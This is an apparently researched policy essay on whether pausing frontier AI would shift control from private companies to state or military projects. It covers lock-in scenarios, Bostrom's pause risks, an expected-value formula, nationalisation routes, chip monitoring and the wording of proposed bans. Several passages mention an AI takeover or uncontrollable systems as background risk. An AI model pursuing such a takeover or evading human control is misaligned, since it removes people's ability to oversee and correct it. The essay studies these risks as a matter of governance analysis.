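# Whether delaying AI would shift control from private companies to state or military projects

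## What is being claimed when people say a delay would hand AI to the state?

Private companies do most of the work of building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In the United States the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. China also relies on private and partly private firms, but the state supervises them much more closely, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes. Some researchers and campaigners want to slow the work down, mostly because they fear someone will build a system nobody can control.

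Some people object to delaying AI because they think a delay would hold companies back while governments and armed forces carried on, so the most powerful systems would come out of a state project with worse values than the companies'. This objection, often presented as a single claim, combines a forecast about who would build those systems with a value judgement about whose values are better, and the evidence for each is different.

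### What a delay could be

A delay is any deliberate slowing of frontier AI, from a short voluntary pause to a long legal ban. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate among longtermists, forecasters and campaigners, sorts the proposals by type. A simple pause is a request that companies stop for a fixed time, such as the six months proposed in a 2023 open letter that thousands of people signed. A surgical pause comes later, when dangerous systems are close, and uses up whatever lead careful developers have over the rest. A regulatory pause lasts until a government has set up an agency to vet new models, much as the US drug regulator vets medicines. A total stop bans the work.

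These proposals differ in who has to act. A company with a clear lead could carry out a surgical pause by itself. Only governments can impose a regulatory pause or a total stop, and a government that imposes one has to decide whether it applies to its own armed forces.

### Why the far future comes into it

Longtermists give great weight to people who may live thousands or millions of years from now. Most political changes matter little over that span because later generations undo them. Control of the first very powerful AI systems would be an exception if it led to lock-in, where some set of values or rulers becomes very hard to change for a very long time.

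Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, explains how that might happen. In its scenario, one power dominates the world after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. It writes a constitution and trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce it. It then puts the AGI in charge of the country, or builds police and military machines that obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no single attack can destroy the system, and periodically reloads the original to check that the working versions have not drifted.

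Past regimes did not have this option. Their rulers died, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that no regime could be sure its supporters would stay loyal. Machines with fixed values would remove that uncertainty.

MacAskill says the dominant power "could be a country or a company". The mechanism works equally well for either, so lock-in makes it more important who gets control without favouring companies over states. He borrows a definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which lock-in happens when the range of likely long-run outcomes becomes much smaller. A world led by the United States and a world led by China might both keep changing for centuries after lock-in and still differ in how good we should expect them to be. MacAskill guesses that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century,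 mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

That figure is a personal judgement, and some writers doubt that lock-in is likely. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias), the economist Robin Hanson is sceptical of the scenarios in which one AI system races ahead of everything else. He adds that even a very durable ruler of Earth would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years, but that is a weaker objection, because a billion years is long enough for most longtermist purposes. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, lists lock-in among the weakest parts of that case in *Weak point in "most important century"* (Cold Takes) and calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Lock-in therefore has a worked-out mechanism, but there is no consensus on how likely it is. Someone who thinks it unlikely still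 has reasons to care who controls powerful AI, but they are the same reasons people have to care about any powerful government or company.

### Ownership, releases and use

A state project is frontier AI development that a government owns or directs. It is also a military project if armed forces or intelligence agencies run it, or if it exists mainly to serve them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives three ways the United States might create a national project: take over existing developers, set up a separate government project, or partner with the companies.

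Hard nationalisation means that the government takes ownership of a company or its main assets. In soft nationalisation, the owners keep their shares while the government gains increasing power over the company's models, releases and customers. The Cairo Review forecasts that the American version will come in stages. First, the government would monitor companies through mandatory reports, model tests and disclosure of large computing clusters. It would then attach conditions to its permission, with a say over some deployments and over access to training runs. Next, it would become involved in companies' operations through classified development and priority for state needs. It would resort to seizure only if these measures failed or a crisis struck.

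A government might also get most of the effect of seizure without taking over any company. The Defense Production Act, a US law of 1950, lets the government put its own orders ahead of a firm's other customers. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how the government could use such powers to monopolise the computing resources that frontier training needs, which would in practice ban such training outside its own project. The law's wording appears to allow this, though lawyers could contest it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats the same law as a less intrusive tool and describes a public-private partnership as more likely. The reasons it gives are partly that the US government has had little interest in, or experience of, large nationalisations for decades, and partly that it would want willing companies.

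"Handing AI to the state" can therefore refer to at least three separate powers, each of which appeared without the others in 2026.

- **Ownership.** OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that any such stake should be passive, with capped or suspended votes and no special power over what models produce. A state in that position would collect a share of the profits and command nothing.
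- **Power over releases.** The US government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's model Fable 5, on the ground that users might be able to bypass its safeguards. It did not own the company.
- **Power over use.** Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon reportedly pushed back. Nobody was arguing about shares or release dates. The question was whether a supplier may forbid its military customer a lawful use.

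Ownership is probably the least important of these to someone worried about lock-in, because MacAskill's mechanism depends on what goal the developers give the system and whom it obeys. A government could decide both while every AI company stayed privately owned, and a 5% stake in each company might not let it decide either.

### Bostrom's version of the argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has put the argument in compact form. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, imagines a pause with a national-security exemption, a clause that leaves military or intelligence work outside the law's limits. Civilian developers have to stop and military ones do not, so activity moves from the civilian to the military sector. Bostrom lists what might follow:

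- more emphasis on destructive uses;
- less transparency and democratic oversight;
- a greater risk of AI-assisted coups, or of power concentration, in which a small group gains control over decisions that many people or institutions used to share;
- "perhaps less competent alignment efforts", alignment being the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend.

Bostrom makes this claim in two sentences, as the fourth item in a list of fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. Other items include pausing too early, secret cheating on a treaty, and an economic recession. Bostrom calls the possibilities "many and quite plausible" but doesn't give a probability for any of the fourteen.

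Bostrom also says the danger depends on the kind of pause. If a leading company slows down on its own, few of the listed harms are likely. A moratorium imposed by one government increases the risk of militarisation. An international ban on all new frontier systems, with effective verification, might avoid that risk but would be more likely to become permanent. The argument therefore counts against pauses that exempt state or military projects, and gives much less reason to oppose delay in general. Bostrom's own tentative advice includes a possible short pause just before full deployment.

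Longtermists who borrow the argument are also relying on a paper about the interests of people alive now. In its simplest model, people have 40 more years to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, so launching at once raises life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone is below about 97 per cent. Delay is harmful in such a model because people die while they wait. Bostrom left the analysis for all future generations to later work, which he says "might never get done" in a note at the head of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

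On that wider view, waiting does much less harm in itself. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays can in theory be best for the long-run future if they lower the risk of extinction or a comparable disaster. A longtermist who opposes a delay therefore has to rely more on arguments about its side effects, and a change in who controls AI is one of the more serious ones. The paper mentions that side effect but does not try to estimate its size.

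### Two premises and a formula

The argument works only if a delay makes a state project more likely to build the AI systems whose control could determine much of what happens afterward. The future must also be worse, in expectation, under state control than under private control.

People can reject either premise and keep the other. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, think public control could align the models to democratic values instead of corporate profits. A reader who agrees might accept that a pause would strengthen the state and see that as a reason to pause. Another reader might dread military control but expect it with or without a delay, and so put little of the blame on the delay.

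A little algebra keeps the premises apart. Let s0 be the chance that a state project builds the decisive systems if there is no delay (the baseline), and s1 the chance if there is one. Let Vs be the expected value of the future under state control, and Vp its expected value under private control. Without a delay the expected value is s0 × Vs + (1 − s0) × Vp. With a delay, s1 replaces s0. If the delay leaves Vs and Vp unchanged, subtracting one from the other gives its effect through this channel:

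(s1 − s0) × (Vs − Vp)

The numbers below are invented to show how the formula behaves, and are not estimates. The scale runs from 0 for the worst future to 100 for the best.

| Case | s0 | s1 | Vp | Vs | Effect of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State control is worse, and the delay makes it a good deal likelier | 0.30 | 0.45 | 60 | 50 | −1.5 |
| The same shift, but state control is better | 0.30 | 0.45 | 60 | 65 | +0.75 |
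| State control is worse, but was likely anyway | 0.60 | 0.65 | 60 | 50 | −0.5 |

In the top row, the delay lowers the expected value from 57 to 55.5. Changing only the judgement about states turns this loss into a gain. In the bottom row, states are judged as bad as in the top row, but the loss is a third as large because the delay makes state control only slightly more likely. Lock-in affects the gap between Vs and Vp. If later generations can undo what the first controllers do, that gap shrinks towards zero, and so does the delay's effect on expected value.

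The formula's most important omission is that a delay may change Vs and Vp themselves. Supporters want a delay because they hope the extra time will lead whoever builds the systems to build them more safely. Accounting for this means adding s1 times the change in Vs, plus (1 − s1) times the change in Vp, to the total. In the top row, a delay that raised both values by 2 points would change the total from −1.5 to +0.5. The correction can also be negative. If the extra time improved private projects by 2 points, while an exempt military project, cut off from outside researchers, got worse by 4, the total in that row would be −2.2.

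Bostrom's worry about less competent alignment is already part of Vs if military projects are always worse at alignment. It belongs in the correction if the pause makes them worse, for example by driving the work into secrecy. Counting it in both would exaggerate the harm.

Sorting developers into two types is also crude. A civilian laboratory that answers to an elected parliament and a secret weapons programme are both state projects. A delay might replace one with the other, or one country's project with another's, without changing the overall chance of state control. Companies under soft nationalisation fit neither type well. The formula also assumes that somebody builds the decisive systems and that only one project does so. A long, well-enforced ban might prevent any such project for decades, and if several projects were close together, perhaps none could lock anything in.

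## How could slowing private companies move the work to governments?

A delay makes a state project more likely only if the work, or the means of doing it, moves from companies to a government. A national-security exemption, as in Bostrom's example, would cause this directly. It could also happen less directly, without an exemption. Campaigning for a delay might alarm officials into funding their own research. The delay would also give governments more time to organise. Companies that lost revenue might have to accept a government buyout or rescue. The agency that enforced the delay would acquire much of what a state project needs, and governments that had promised to stop might continue in secret.

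### Alarm

Campaigners for a delay have to persuade officials that AI could become immensely powerful and that private companies should not be left in charge of it. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that officials who accept this will want the technology for themselves. He says the US government has funded every important new technology of the past century, and that with AI it "will drive research and development for military purposes". The research would continue, most likely under the military and with the same researchers.

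Landau-Taylor's best evidence comes from the private sector, where early warnings about superintelligence helped create the companies that now build frontier AI. Peter Thiel, the first investor in DeepMind, met its founder at an event held by Eliezer Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, which existed to warn about such systems. Yudkowsky's arguments also inspired the founders of OpenAI. Landau-Taylor recalls asking two leading figures in 2013 whether raising awareness might lead people to speed up the research, and both thought it entirely plausible.

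The claim that control would pass from entrepreneurs to generals is weaker. Landau-Taylor lists no cases for his claim about the past century, though *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* gives nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications as examples of technologies with far more state involvement than AI has had. R Street's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* links talk of nationalisation to the debut of ChatGPT, and then to Anthropic's warning in 2026 that its Mythos model was too powerful for immediate public release. A capable product can therefore alarm officials even if nobody is campaigning for a delay, so that alarm belongs in the baseline and is not an effect of the campaign.

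Officials would also have to believe that AI will be decisive, but not that it will be impossible to control. If they believed both, building it quickly would make little sense. Landau-Taylor expects them to take the promise of power seriously and only pay lip service to the warning. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, is more hopeful, and thinks leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably also be worried enough to enforce the restraint on others. Barnett works at Yudkowsky's institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which now wants a global halt.

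An exchange from the 2023 debate on pausing AI, when GPT-4 was the leading model, is still relevant. A critic of a pause had predicted that companies would move abroad to escape it, that governments would leave hardware research alone, and that pausing countries might go to war with countries that carried on. A commenter objected that these predictions assume different government views of AI. If governments see AI as an important but ordinary industry, companies can relocate, but no one will go to war over it. If governments see it as a threat worth a war, they will first apply all the economic and diplomatic pressure they can, and most countries under the influence of the United States or China will give way. The commenter argued that treating AI as a security matter might therefore make a global pause easier, but did not find this reassuring, because it could also encourage military development.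 Landau-Taylor's prediction is one of two possible outcomes once officials are alarmed, and his essay doesn't show that it is the more likely one.

He also argues more broadly that delay would achieve nothing, because American institutions are getting worse and will handle AI less well in ten years than now. On a forum page that shares the essay's title, *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, readers replied that most advocates of delay want time for technical work on alignment, which accumulates, and are not counting on better institutions. Another commenter doubted that even a hundred years of such work would be enough. This dispute affects how useful a delay would be, but not whether alarmed officials would start a military project.

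### Time

A government that wants a frontier project has to find money, pass laws, hire people and build or commandeer data centres. That takes years, and companies may finish first. *Whether governments will control AGI is important* treats timing as the main uncertainty. It argues that governments will probably pursue AGI and try to stop others from having it, but may not act in time to keep it from spreading. If governments would otherwise be too late, slowing companies could let a government get there first.

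Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 world, one of today's leading American companies very likely builds the decisive systems. By 2035 other companies or a government project may have overtaken them, and by 2045 China is as likely as the United States to lead. The note says that "Government control becomes more likely as timelines lengthen", but gives no probability and only a sentence or two of argument.

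It does quantify a related danger, extreme power concentration, which it defines as fewer than 20 people controlling nearly all the world's resources. One of its two researchers estimates how likely each country is to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could resist it. The researcher puts the risk of a coup at 22, 10 and 7 per cent for the three dates if the United States gains one, and the chance of extreme concentration at about 50 per cent for every date if China does. Multiplying these probabilities gives the last three columns.

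| Research automated by | US gains decisive lead | China gains decisive lead | Risk arising in the US | Risk arising in China | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 85% | 10% | 19% | 5% | 24% |
| 2035 | 55% | 30% | 6% | 15% | 21% |
| 2045 | 35% | 50% | 2% | 25% | 27% |

On these guesses, waiting until 2035 slightly lowers the total risk, because the chance of a coup in the United States falls faster than the chance of a Chinese lead rises. Waiting until 2045 raises the total risk. After adding other considerations, both researchers rated the 2035 world highest, assuming AI itself does not take over. They judged it 30 to 50 per cent more valuable than the 2027 world and 55 to 90 per cent more valuable than the 2045 world. They add that they could easily have rated 2027 highest if they had done the same exercise on a different day.

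The estimates do not distinguish between an American company and an American state project. They concern shifts between countries and provide very little evidence about a shift from companies to the state within one country.

Forethought's comparison of earlier and later AI arrival is also hard to apply to a deliberate delay. Forethought expects that if AI arrives later, progress will be slower once research is automated, partly because hard research problems cause both. A law that postponed an achievable system from 2027 to 2035 wouldn't make the research harder. Chips would keep improving unless the law covered them too, so progress might be abrupt when the law ended. If it were, some of the benefits Forethought associates with arrival in 2035 would disappear, but governments would still have had eight more years to prepare.

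A six-month pause gives governments very little time to build their own AI projects. A longer delay gives them more, but it also helps legislatures, courts and treaty negotiators, so whether it favours a state project depends on how governments use the time.

### Weakened companies

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes investment in frontier AI as a bet on rapid development. Investors cannot recover what they have already spent on building, and they have priced the rest of their investment on the same assumption. A delay would make the bet fail, because companies would still owe money for the chips and data centres they had ordered, without revenue from the next model to pay for them.

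A former technical worker at a frontier company has traced how such trouble might end in state control. The scenario in the 2026 essay by jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, begins with government pressure on one company, but much of it could follow from a delay as well:

1. Investors start to price in political risk, and the company's valuation falls.
2. It can no longer raise enough to meet commitments for computing power that run to billions or tens of billions of dollars.
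3. The government cannot let it fail, because the largest cloud companies stand behind those commitments.
4. Officials guarantee the loans, and in return they demand board seats, regular reports and more classified work.

jhallard calls this the bailout trap. How hard a delay would push companies into it depends on what they could still sell. The regime Barnett describes bans large new training runs but lets companies go on running existing models, so they would keep much of their income. A ban on selling current systems would ruin them far faster.

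If the rescue happens, the state gains influence over chips, buildings and contracts, but it may not gain a working frontier laboratory. According to jhallard, a laboratory's success depends largely on tacit knowledge that people cannot write down and a government cannot seize. A researcher at the 99th percentile may earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th. Many of the core staff already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and California does not enforce non-compete agreements. Meta hired leading researchers on packages worth tens of millions but, when the essay appeared, had still not regained a place among the top American laboratories. The scenario ends with the government controlling a company that has fallen behind. The economist Tyler Cowen reaches a similar view by considering organisational capacity. TBPN Digest's *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026) summarises his argument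 that private firms built the strongest models, even in China.

This is informed testimony, but it is a thought experiment with invented details, and its main real example is one company hiring from others. It also assumes that rivals keep racing, because staff can leave a half-nationalised laboratory for a better one only if a better one is open. If a delay applied to companies but not to the state, the government's project might be the only legal place to do frontier work. jhallard thinks the best researchers care more about mission, prestige and interesting problems than about another million dollars. Some would refuse to work for a military project on any terms, but others would go wherever the interesting problems were. The shortage of talent is therefore a good reason to doubt that a government could take over a company today, but a weaker one under the kind of delay that worries Bostrom.

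Automation may also make AI companies easier for governments to control. A laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers stops functioning under heavy government pressure. If 15 executives oversee mostly automated research, the laboratory is more like a defence contractor, which governments have decades of experience dealing with. jhallard calls waiting for this "nationalization by patience". AI already writes most of the leading companies' code, though nobody knows when it will replace the judgement of the core staff. A strict delay would also slow this automation, because the tools that automate research come from frontier development.

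Governments mostly buy their AI from private companies. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes the US government as choosing which vendors will help build the systems it depends on, and on what terms. Intelligence officials already use Anthropic's Claude to interpret data and help plan operations, according to TBPN Digest. jhallard thinks a model the government has acquired stops being the best available within three months. Halting the companies would therefore also cut off the armed forces' supply of better models.

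Generals who expected a pause to cut off their supply of AI from private companies might oppose it, or ask for an exemption and pay the same companies to continue as contractors. The pause would cut off that supply only if it also covered work done for the armed forces.

### Enforcement

Enforcing a delay would give officials information that a government could use to run its own AI project. They would have to know where the chips are, and under broader proposals they would also learn what companies' models can do and which people are worth hiring. Barnett's plan would have governments move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would make training cheaper. He also wants companies to report their models' capabilities and their stocks of hardware, and suggests on-site inspectors. *An International Agreement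 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, gives its technical body separate divisions for tracking chips, checking their use and controlling research.

MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* acknowledges that export controls and better protection of models and algorithmic secrets would help a global halt and an American national project equally. It also warns that central control of computing power brings a major risk of authoritarian rule. A separate proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, deliberately combines regulation and international monitoring with a US-led public-private project. That project would get the most advanced chips first and might eventually be their only buyer. The proposal would reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one.

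But having a register of chips would not enable a government to train a model. Inspectors learn to recognise forbidden work, which is easier than doing it well, and the companies' staff would still have the tacit knowledge. The government could, however, use the register to direct chips to a favoured developer or shut down everyone else.

How an enforcer is governed matters more than its expertise. Under the draft treaty, any member of the Executive Council can veto the technical body's decisions, so no single country could easily turn that body into its own laboratory. No foreign government could veto a national licensing agency's decisions. The monitored data centres would still be located in individual countries, so if the treaty collapsed, its protection would end and each government would find the chips within its borders already gathered and catalogued.

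### Secrecy

A government could sign an agreement and then break it. Barnett thinks states that foresee a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and might refuse to let inspectors into military data centres or classified research programmes. Refusing would undermine the agreement even if the buildings were empty, because rivals could not tell whether they were.

A government's ability to hide an AI project depends partly on how much computing power the project needs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that as dangerous work requires less computing power, the first part of enforcement to fail is finding hidden computing power. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so today's frontier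 projects are at or above the size satellites can reliably detect.

Existing chips are harder to account for. Using public sources, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Most of the rest probably belong to ordinary smaller firms, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, enough for several frontier training runs. Epoch AI found the buildings that house the chips for only 15 per cent of the total. Intelligence agencies would find more than a public catalogue does, but nobody has shown how much more.

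Research is harder to detect than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that about half of the algorithmic innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could find every cluster of that size. But promising ideas often fail at larger scales, so a covert project would eventually need a bigger cluster, which would be easier to detect.

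A covert project would also need researchers. Those who can advance the frontier number in the thousands or tens of thousands, and Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit the best of them without anyone noticing. Scher suggests paying whistleblowers, offering asylum to their families and interviewing researchers regularly. These checks would be much less effective if AI systems took over the research, because software is easy to copy and hard to find. A covert project could also start from the best models companies had already trained. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, and nobody knows how to verify that a government has deleted every copy.

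Scher guesses that if a ban made frontier research a crime, total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If that is roughly right, covert state programmes might do most of the remaining frontier work, so a state would be the most likely builder of any decisive system. But with so little work going on, such a system would arrive much later, or perhaps never.

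### A takeover as a way of slowing down

Some people who worry about AI would welcome a government takeover because they expect it to slow development. In forum discussions, some argue that a government should nationalise the companies and then proceed carefully. They argue that the project would have no product to launch or investors to please. Its researchers could share safety findings that companies now keep from one another, and none could leave to found a competitor. They would also welcome the disruption caused by the changeover itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* partly agrees, because officials could more easily halt one project than several.

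jhallard also expects a slowdown but counts it as a loss, because the American lead over Chinese laboratories was only about seven months in early 2026. That lead is also the main reason to doubt that a state project would stay slow. *Should we nationalize AI development?* sets less racing between companies against more racing between nations, which could turn violent, and adds that governments know less about extinction risk than the leading companies do. MIRI's researchers rate an American national project as high-risk for loss of control, war and lock-in, because they assume it would exist to win a race. Bureaucracy would slow such a project down and fear of a rival would speed it up. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the rival has stopped too.

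Opponents of a delay sometimes argue both that governments cannot build frontier AI and that a pause would give governments control of it. Both claims can be true only if the state takes over the companies' staff as well as their computers, or if the state that gains control is a foreign one whose companies did not pause.

### Which kinds of delay open which routes

The table ranks the routes by how much they depend on the delay's design, from most to least. A partial delay leaves some developers, such as a country's own armed forces, free to continue.

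| Route | Must the delay be national? | Must it be long? | Must it be partial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened companies | It helps: rivals abroad give the state a reason to keep the assets working | Yes, long enough to exhaust the companies' money | Yes, or the state cannot use what it acquires |
| Enforcement | Mostly: a treaty body can have foreign vetoes | Somewhat: registers and inspectors take time to build up | Yes, or the enforcer's government cannot train models either |
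| Time | No | Yes | Partly: a full halt stops training but not planning |
| Secrecy | No: it is mainly a problem for treaties | Somewhat: hidden work needs fewer chips as methods improve | No: a state with an exemption has little to hide |
| Alarm | No | No: it needs no delay at all | No, though a halt that bound the state would block it |

A long national pause that exempted the military would open every route except secrecy. A pause of a few months would leave alarm as almost the only route, and a treaty that bound governments as well as companies would leave mainly secrecy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that a short pause could be domestic, because most frontier development happens in the United States, but that a longer halt has to be global. So the researchers who argue hardest for a halt already reject a long national pause, the design that would most help a state project.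 A country could still end up with such a pause by accident, if a domestic pause meant to be brief stayed in force after treaty talks failed.

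## Do current proposals for a pause bind governments and armed forces?

If a pause exempted national security, as in Bostrom's example, the researchers, chips and demand for better AI would still exist, but only defence projects could lawfully use those researchers and chips to build it.

The size of this shift depends partly on how much the law forbids, since companies have little reason to change customers to avoid a minor restriction. It also depends on whether the law exempts only government bodies or all defence work. If it exempts only government bodies, an army has to hire the researchers and acquire the machines itself. If it exempts all defence work, a company can keep its staff and data centres and take a military contract.

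The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, already exempts AI systems that are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exemption depends on purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as ministries. Because the purpose must be exclusive, a company that sells one system to both hospitals and an army still has to meet the Act's rules for it.

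The exemption has probably moved very little frontier work, because the Act lets developers keep building. Those who train general-purpose models with more than 10^25 operations in total have extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, but few companies would give up the civilian market to avoid them. Under a ban, there would be no civilian market for new models, so the same exemption would be far more tempting.

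The EU AI Act's military exemption is more worrying for its history than for its effects so far. The European Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only systems for military purposes. Member governments, which were helping to write the law and whose own agencies stood to gain from the exemption, widened it to cover defence and national security during the negotiations.

### Whether "no person" includes the Pentagon

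The most far-reaching American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

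The bill adds a temporary pause to this permanent ban. According to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026), the pause would cover systems trained on 10^25 or more operations, the same figure the EU uses. It would start immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

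The bill would also cover some existing systems. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill would bar any person from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, and that a company's internal use would count as deployment. The first trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can automate such research, so companies might have to give up models they already run. If the armed forces could keep theirs, they would have a large lead from the day the law took effect.

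Whether current proposals could bind governments and armed forces is unsettled. The summary contains no military exemption, but it also doesn't mention federal agencies, the armed forces or their contractors. Much depends on whether the word "person" covers the government. American courts presume that it doesn't, unless a statute defines it otherwise. The Supreme Court applied that presumption in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019), holding that a federal agency was not a "person" entitled to use a new procedure for challenging patents. But the presumption can be overcome. In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), the Court read the words "no person" in a communications law as forbidding wiretaps by federal agents.

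Several parts of the bill suit companies better than government departments. Entities that break the law would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", but the Pentagon cannot be dissolved like a company. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes rules under which firms would submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. A classified military model would never be released to the public, so it would not reach the second step. However, the ban on possession does not depend on public release, and a law meant to stop anyone from building an uncontrollable machine would make little sense if it exempted the military, one of the richest buyers in the country.

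The bill's effect on contractors is clearer. A company is a person in the ordinary legal sense, even when it works under a defence contract. Unless the bill separately exempts contractors, it would stop OpenAI or Anthropic from building a forbidden system for the Pentagon as well as for the public. An exempt agency would have to do the work with its own employees, and the companies' tacit knowledge is hard to transfer. So even if a court decided that "person" excluded federal agencies, the exemption would be much narrower than the EU's.

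The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, compare their maximum prison term of 20 years to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The US Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime to build or possess an atomic weapon without the government's authority, while the government's own laboratories design them. A ban on superintelligence that copied this law would stop private companies but exempt the government, which is a problem for anyone who fears military control. Sanders and Casar don't seem to want this, since they also propose to seek a ban "anywhere in the world", but a short amendment could add such an exemption.

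British law has a similar presumption. An Act of Parliament binds the Crown, which includes ministries and the armed forces, only through express words or necessary implication, so the UK Supreme Court held in 2017 that the ban on smoking in enclosed public places did not apply in state-run prisons. The campaign group ControlAI wants Parliament to legislate against superintelligence. Any bill it backs would need a clause binding the Crown. Without one, the law might well restrain Google DeepMind in London but not the Ministry of Defence.

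A clause that binds governments and armed forces is easy to write. *our proposed bill*, a model law on an undated American campaign page, allows "No exemption for military, government, commercial, or civilian use" and has a separate rule for military, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies. It is a campaigners' draft and is not before Congress, but the same wording would work in a bill that was.

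Members of Congress have also proposed bills that restrain the Defense Department by name. *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, describes a bill that would stop the department from using AI for three purposes, including domestic mass surveillance and launching nuclear weapons. Senator Gillibrand's bill of June 2026, the U.S. Senate's *To provide for secure and accountable use of artificial intelligence* (2026), also concerns the department. A court might take such bills as a sign that Congress names the armed forces when it means to include them. The bills would not fill the gap themselves, because they deal with how the department uses AI, and it could obey all three of Slotkin's limits while training the most powerful model in the world.

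### Who would inspect the government

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Sanders introduced in March, mostly avoids the problem of who counts as a person, because its main clause restricts construction. Under the draft text from his office, nobody may start or continue building or upgrading an AI data centre until Congress has passed laws on product safety, jobs, electricity bills and several other matters, and has expressly ended the moratorium.

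Under the draft, a site counts as an AI data centre if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models at scale. It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has servers that are liquid-cooled or use a great deal of power. The draft makes no exception for government or military sites, so as written it would stop a new Pentagon data centre as well as a new Google one.

But the moratorium on construction would not stop companies or governments from training models in existing data centres. If nobody could add capacity, priority access to existing chips would become more valuable, and the US government might be able to claim it under the Defense Production Act. The bill could therefore help a state project even without exempting it. Other countries could also keep building data centres. The draft tries to prevent this by banning exports of AI computing hardware to countries without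 comparable laws, but the ban would have little effect on a country that made its own chips.

The Energy Secretary would enforce the draft, and could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, carry out inspections and make future permits depend on compliance. The draft sets no fines or prison terms, and losing a future permit would worry a commercial builder more than an army. The Secretary is also responsible for the national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons and run very large supercomputers, so the department would be inspecting its own sites. Senator Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would put the government's programme for evaluating advanced AI in the same department.

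Public reporting would also conflict with military secrecy. The Energy Secretary would have to publish a quarterly report on each AI data centre, covering its finances, energy use and any agreements with government bodies. A site could not appear in these reports and stay classified. The armed forces would probably ask Congress for an exception, and the request would sound reasonable.

The Sanders-Casar bill would give enforcement to the new department, which would have no weapons laboratories to protect. But the department's head would serve the same president as the defence secretary, and the president could settle a dispute between them in private. Parts of the US executive branch rarely sue each other. A rule that clearly covered the Pentagon might therefore have little effect unless Congress, independent inspectors or foreign governments could check whether the Pentagon was obeying it.

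### Agreements between governments

A treaty avoids the argument over "person" because governments themselves are the parties. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, would have governments promise not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone under their jurisdiction from building it. The drafters write that they are not well versed in international law and offer the text as an illustration.

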